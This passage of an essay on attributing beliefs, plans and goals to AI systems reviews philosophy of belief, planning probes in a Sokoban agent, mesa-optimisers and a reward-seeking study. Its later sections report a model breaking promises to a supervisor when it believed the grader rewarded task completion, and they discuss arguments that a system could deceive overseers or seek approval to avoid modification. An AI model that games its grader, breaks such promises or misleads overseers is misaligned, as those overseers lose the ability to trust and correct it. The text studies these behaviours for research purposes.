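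One way to reduce this risk is to keep edits close to what the network does by itself. With α and β set to 1, the teleportation edit only replaces one intersection's average contribution with another's. The model then made the predicted move in 76.5 per cent of cases, compared with 93 per cent at the strength that worked best. The lower figure is better evidence about ordinary driving because it does not depend on making the position signal unusually strong.

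## Attributing beliefs, plans and goals without a stored counterpart

Whether the unedited taxi model was trying to take short routes depends partly on what trying involves. Philosophers disagree about this, and the disagreement matters most when a system behaves as if it had a belief, plan or goal but nobody has found a matching internal state.

Suppose a company uses a language model to plan deliveries, and the model always behaves as though a certain bridge is closed. It sends vans the long way round, allows extra time and warns customers on the far bank. Researchers search the model's activations for a state that represents the closure and find none. Does the model believe that the bridge is closed?

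### Three accounts of belief

Representationalists say that to believe something is, at least in central cases, to have an internal representation with that content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) attributes this view to most contemporary philosophers of mind. The representation must play the right role, which includes being available for drawing conclusions and for choosing means to an end. Representationalists disagree about its form. Fodor thought beliefs resemble sentences, while others compare them to maps. Moving a mountain on a map immediately changes its distance from every town, whereas someone who changes a sentence about the mountain still has to work out the consequences. Researchers who looked only for something like the sentence "the bridge is closed" might therefore miss a map that leaves the bridge out.

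Dispositionalists think the pattern of what someone does and would do is fundamental to belief. The encyclopedia illustrates the appeal of this view with Rudolfo, an alien who steps out of a spacecraft and becomes a tax lawyer and football fan. It seems natural to say that Rudolfo believes a field goal is worth three points, even if we know almost nothing about what is in his head. Schwitzgebel, in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, includes behavioural, cognitive and phenomenal dispositions in the pattern. Cognitive dispositions include drawing the right conclusions, and phenomenal ones concern experience, such as feeling surprised to see a van cross the bridge. A model without conscious experience could fit this profile only in part.

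Schwitzgebel objects that representationalism mistakes a "cartoon sketch of the mind" for the mind's real structure. For example, someone who gets up to fetch a beer may believe that there is beer in the fridge, that it is on the bottom shelf and that several bottles are left. If each belief were a separate stored item, there should be a fact about which one made the person stand up, which is hard to believe. Researchers can investigate such questions in a network by editing one candidate state at a time. But the experiments that edited a network to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome suggest that a large group of features will often be responsible, which helps Schwitzgebel's case.

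Dispositionalism has its own difficulties, because how people act on a belief depends on their other beliefs and desires. Someone who expects rain but likes getting wet won't take an umbrella. People also hide beliefs, so a Muscovite who privately condemned Stalin's purges in 1937 might have behaved like any loyal citizen. *Against dispositionalism* proposes instead that beliefs are relations to structured mental representations, and that general facts about how people acquire, store and change beliefs determine what those relations are.

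Dennett judges an attribution of belief by how well it predicts behavior. His method of prediction, the intentional stance, is to treat a system as rational, work out what it ought to believe and want, and expect it to act accordingly. Critics objected that if only prediction matters, beliefs are useful fictions. Dennett replied in 1991 with the idea of real patterns. A pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a complete list of the data. Dennett imagined a chess computer built entirely from live and dead cells in the Game of Life. You could predict its next move by calculating every cell, or you could ask what a good player would do. The second method takes far less work but is occasionally wrong, and Dennett thinks it succeeds because the pattern is real.

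| Account | Does the model believe that the bridge is closed? | What could change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Representationalism | No, if the search was good enough to find such a state; otherwise unknown | A state with this content that the model uses in its reasoning |
| Dispositionalism | Largely, if it also draws the right conclusions | Situations in which it acts or reasons as if the bridge were open |
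| Intentional stance | Yes, while the attribution predicts well | Repeated failures of prediction |

### The lookup-table objection

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that holds an intelligent conversation by looking up replies in a database of all possible exchanges. The machine, now called Blockhead, behaves like a person with beliefs, and an observer could predict its replies by assuming it had them. Yet most people think that a machine which only matches strings believes nothing. If they are right, a system can behave as if it has beliefs, and be predictable on that assumption, without having any.

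One reply is that nobody could build Blockhead. If a conversation allows just ten sensible choices for each word, there are 10¹⁰⁰ sensible conversations of 100 words, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Dennett has argued along these lines that tests of intelligence need not guard against such machines. So when a machine holds a long, sensible conversation, we have good reason to infer that it uses something better than a lookup table. But Block's argument requires only that Blockhead be conceivable, because the dispute is about what belief is.

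Schwitzgebel's version of dispositionalism permits the better reply that Blockhead lacks the cognitive dispositions of a believer, because it takes every answer straight from its database and never draws a conclusion. Whether a system draws conclusions depends on what happens inside it, so a dispositionalist who gives this reply must accept that internal processing matters, but can still deny that every belief needs its own stored item. Blockhead therefore shows at most that belief requires the right kind of process.

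Language models are not literally Blockheads. Millière and Buckner point out that the models produce text that is not in their training data and have a limited capacity to memorise. Some of the models' answers to particular questions may still come from something close to a lookup table.

### Grading understanding by its mechanism

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, use this possibility to replace a yes-or-no question with a scale. They think of understanding as grasping connections, and distinguish three forms of it by the mechanisms that make the connections:

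- Conceptual understanding requires a feature that unites different descriptions of one thing.
- State-of-the-world understanding requires links between features that correspond to particular facts, such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player, and that the model can update as the world changes.
- Principled understanding requires a compact circuit that connects many facts, so that the model need not memorise each one.

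Their example of conceptual understanding is a feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. When researchers fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge.

During training, a network can replace memorisation with principled understanding. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) describes a network that learned addition on a clock face. At first it got every sum in its training data right but did badly on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it had learned a general method, and it then discarded what it had memorised.

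On this scale, the delivery model would not count as understanding that the bridge is closed until someone found the links between features. However, the scale does not require a representation for everything a model understands. The circuit behind principled understanding works on representations of numbers or facts, but it can apply the general method without representing that method, just as a calculator's circuit can add numbers without representing the rule for carrying digits.

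Beckmann and Queloz also stress that a single model uses both sophisticated and crude mechanisms. A model might plan routes with a good internal map but answer questions about tolls from memorised phrases, so its understanding of one task is poor evidence that it understands another.

### Representations and dispositions together

Goldstein and Levinstein think beliefs and desires require both internal representations and stable dispositions to act. They check language models against five conditions that philosophers have placed on representation: carrying information, causing behaviour, supporting familiar patterns of reasoning, mirroring the structure of what is represented, and arising from a process of selection. They rely on experiments like those with Othello-GPT to conclude that language models meet all five.

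Even a state that meets these conditions may not be a belief. A model writing dialogue for a liar might represent that the bridge is closed without taking it to be true. According to Millière and Buckner, Herrmann and Levinstein also require belief-like states to track the truth, be consistent with one another, be readable by the same method across different subjects, and guide what the model says. Existing methods do not meet this standard. Probes trained to separate true statements from false ones did worse than chance when researchers tested them on negations of the same statements. The probes had probably learned something that only correlates with truth.

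Goldstein and Levinstein are less sure about dispositions. They cite experiments in which OpenAI's models played the Ultimatum Game, where one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. ChatGPT-3 tended to offer more after playing the responder. Goldstein and Levinstein think this kind of adjustment suggests strategic thinking, but it could equally be an effect of the earlier text in the prompt. They regard sensitivity to prompts as perhaps the most serious threat to attributing beliefs and desires. If a slight change of wording makes a model behave very differently, it is hard to see its actions as means to one end.

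Coding agents are better evidence, since they divide a large task into parts, test their work and try again when something fails. But Goldstein and Levinstein note that users set the agents' goals, that the agents start each session afresh, and that their tendencies come from several sources that may conflict. An agent that kept notes between sessions would not have to start afresh. Having goals set by users seems a less serious problem, because an employee who takes on a manager's goal still has that goal.

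Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two ways to reconcile unstable behaviour with belief. Each conversation might produce a different agent with its own beliefs and desires, so that one instance wants to win at chess and another wants to write a poem. Alternatively, all the conversations might serve one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and a model that contradicts itself might be saying things it does not believe. The second suggestion could explain almost any behaviour unless someone can say what a model with this goal would do that other models would not. They consider the evidence inconclusive overall, but expect representationalists to make faster progress, since researchers have complete access to a network's internal states. Those states are numbers, however, which researchers still have to interpret.

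### Planning without a planning module

In research on the puzzle game Sokoban, people attributed planning to a network years before anyone found a plan in it. The player pushes boxes around a walled grid onto targets, and a careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. In 2019 Guez and colleagues trained networks on the game by reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely if they lead to reward. Their method was model-free, meaning they gave the networks no explicit model for predicting the results of actions and no search procedure.

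The networks nevertheless played as if they planned. They did better when they had extra time to compute before moving, and in later tests they outperformed MuZero, which does have an explicit model and a search procedure. But a complicated set of rules of thumb might have produced the same behaviour.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, tried to decide between these explanations. They define planning as forming possible sequences of actions, evaluating them by predicting their consequences, and letting the results influence what the agent does. They studied a three-layer network that keeps 32 numbers in each layer for every square of an eight-by-eight board. They trained one set of linear probes to predict whether and in which direction the agent would next push a box off each square, and another to predict the direction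 from which the agent would next step onto it. Both sets did far better than probes that received only the board. Together, the predictions usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets.

When Bush and colleagues made the agent wait for five moves before acting, the paths became better predictions of its later moves. They also watched paths grow forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, and saw the agent abandon a route that turned out to be blocked. This evidence that the agent evaluates plans consists mainly of selected examples, so it is weaker than the evidence that the agent forms them.

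To test whether the plans affect behaviour, the team designed levels with a short route and a longer one. The agent normally took the short route. The researchers then changed the numbers g for particular squares:

g ← g + w,

where w is the vector that a probe had learned for "never" or for a direction. They added "never" along the short route and a direction at the start of the long one. An edit succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route.

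| What the edit redirected | Success with the probes' vectors, by layer | Success with random vectors, by layer |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own path | 95%, 90%, 99% | 34%, 30%, 28% |
| The path of a box | 56%, 73%, 81% | 32%, 31%, 4% |

Random vectors worked surprisingly often, though their success varied greatly, and the probes' vectors were much more reliable. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) then worked out part of how a network of this type plans. Its activations hold the planned pushes, and its weights encode how each push changes a box's position. When a path meets an obstacle, a negative signal spreads back along it and removes the last few steps, so another path can develop. This gives a mechanism for the evaluation that Bush and colleagues had only observed.

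If both teams had found nothing, the agent would still have played just as well and gained just as much from extra time. Dennett could still have said that it planned, because that attribution would have predicted its play equally well. But Bush and colleagues' definition concerns how an agent chooses, so good play can support the claim that it plans but can't establish it. The fair conclusion would have been that the agent behaved like a planner on these puzzles, by some unknown method.

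Even if the probes had found no plan, the agent could still have been planning. The probes looked for one direction per square, and an agent might instead encode a plan as a pattern over the whole board. It might also try out sequences of moves and keep only a score for each possible next move. A probe applied at the end would then find no plan, even though the agent had considered many. A much better reason to withdraw the claim would be a set of rules of thumb that explained all of the agent's play, including its gains from extra time.

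### Goals that no part states

In 2019 Evan Hubinger and four colleagues gave an influential definition of a learned optimiser, which they called a mesa-optimiser. It is a trained system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective it represents explicitly. The definition excludes things that merely serve a purpose, such as a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle but does not search for ways to do so. Requiring an explicit objective also gives researchers something definite to compare with the objective the developers intended.

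However, a system can pursue an end without representing it. For example, the dimensions of the arms and linkage in Watt's governor determine the engine's target speed, but no part of the governor represents that speed. Similarly, the Sokoban agent may favour paths that join boxes to targets because of how its paths grow, without representing that joining them is good.

Behaviour in familiar conditions may also not show which goal a system pursues, or whether it pursues one. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a level. The agent learned to run right, which requires no goal, rather than to seek the coin, but this became clear only when the researchers moved the coin.

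Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI, argued in 2023 that a system might also deceive without having a component dedicated to deception. He imagined developers who train a system until it no longer has recognisably deceptive thoughts. The system still has general skills for getting past obstacles, such as restating a problem in other terms and solving it there. If the developers' oversight interferes with its task, those skills may lead it to a solution that misleads them. Misleading an overseer would in fact help with many tasks, and a good enough problem-solver may use that fact as it would any other. Someone who searched the system for a deceptive component would find only abilities that the developers wanted it to have.

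The strongest reply is that pursuing an end in new settings requires some internal stand-in. Suppose that two situations, s₁ and s₂, call for different actions if a system is to reach the same end. Let f(s) be the internal state from which the system chooses its action. If

f(s₁) = f(s₂),

the system will behave in the same way in both situations and fail in at least one of them. To mislead both an overseer who reads its logs and one who watches its screen, a system would have to respond to the difference between them. Something inside it must therefore vary with what the overseer can see. A large table could also contain this variation, but a table would not help with an overseer of a new kind.

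This reply is convincing about circumstances but less so about goals. A goal that changes from one occasion to the next must leave some trace in f, because the same situation calls for different actions depending on the goal. The taxi model, for example, has to represent its destination in some form, and researchers found it in the goal compass. But a system doesn't need a varying state to carry a goal that never changes, as the governor's desired speed shows. Researchers who suspect a system of deception are therefore more likely to find a representation of the overseer than one of the aim to deceive. Finding the overseer represented would be only weak evidence of deception, since an honest system also needs to represent who will read its reports.

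### Measuring a motive without locating it

Researchers can test whether a model's real goal is to please someone if they can change what the model believes will please them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, did this with the automated graders that score a model's outputs during reinforcement learning. A model that does what its developers intend behaves the same as one that does whatever the grader rewards, as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend.

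The researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, including news articles, company memos and academic papers. For one copy, the documents reported that graders reward a certain style of programming and that users prefer the opposite style. For the other copy, they reversed the two preferences. The documents did not describe any model acting on these preferences, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. The measure is

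gap = rate(grader prefers f, users prefer not-f) − rate(grader prefers not-f, users prefer f),

where f is a feature of the code and the rate is how often the model's code has it. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. In other versions, the grader's opponent was OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law.

The opposing authority is essential. In early trials with only one authority, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favoured a certain style, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style. Højmark and colleagues also avoided stating the preferences in the prompt, because models often recognised such statements as a test.

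They applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew during the run, while the gaps between other authorities changed much less. The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, also reports an honesty test in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed for its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

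| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's behavior depended heavily on what it had learned about the grader. It mostly kept its promises when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty, so it did not simply have a habit of breaking them, but it was not reliably honest either.

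To check the method, the team trained three other models to please users, graders or OpenAI's leadership. The measure mostly identified the right authority, but on three of the four sets of tasks the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to weak training. A change in the gap between two versions of one model is therefore better evidence than the size of a single gap. Their main result is such a change, but it comes from only one training run.

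Højmark and colleagues combine two of the accounts of belief. They define reward-seeking in terms of representation, so a model that earns high rewards without representing its grader does not count. But they measure it by the model's dispositions and never look for the representation. The difference between the two copies shows that the model retains what it learned from the documents and that this affects its choices. The model also sometimes mentions the grader's preferences in its written reasoning before following them, but neither result shows what form the information takes.

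Other work supplies some of the missing internal evidence. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic found its model Claude Fable 5 internally distinguishes environments that are easier to exploit for reward from harder ones. Steering against a representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. These results concern a different model, but they suggest that the representation in the definition can exist and affect behaviour.

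The measure cannot distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other goal, for example by avoiding being modified. The two should behave differently once the grader loses its power over them, so another behavioural test might distinguish them.

### What a search for features can rule out

As with failed probes, a search that finds nothing can rule out a state only if the method would probably have found it if it existed. A search can also undermine an attribution by finding a different mechanism that explains all the same behaviour.

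Even a thorough search for features can miss an aim that lies in a system's procedure or surroundings, or a state that forms only in untested conditions. Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to vary in this way, so that a model might ignore graders in ordinary conversation but think about them when it writes code. An auditor who finds no feature for deception in a set of conversations cannot conclude from that alone that the model will not deceive anyone when it works as an agent.

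Behavioural tests can also miss what they are meant to detect. Højmark and colleagues warn that if their method found no gap in a new model, this could mean that the model does not seek reward, or that it did not absorb the documents well enough to act on them.

Researchers can use a behavioural test to direct the search. They could tell the delivery model that the bridge has reopened. If its routes, time estimates and warnings all changed together, they could compare its activations before and after the news and transfer the differences from one run to the other, a few at a time. A small set that switched all three kinds of behaviour would be a good candidate for the missing belief. If each kind of behaviour depended on a different set, the model would have several separate habits that happen to be consistent about the bridge. A representationalist would then have good reason to deny that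 the model has a single belief about the closure, while a dispositionalist could still say it believes the bridge is closed.
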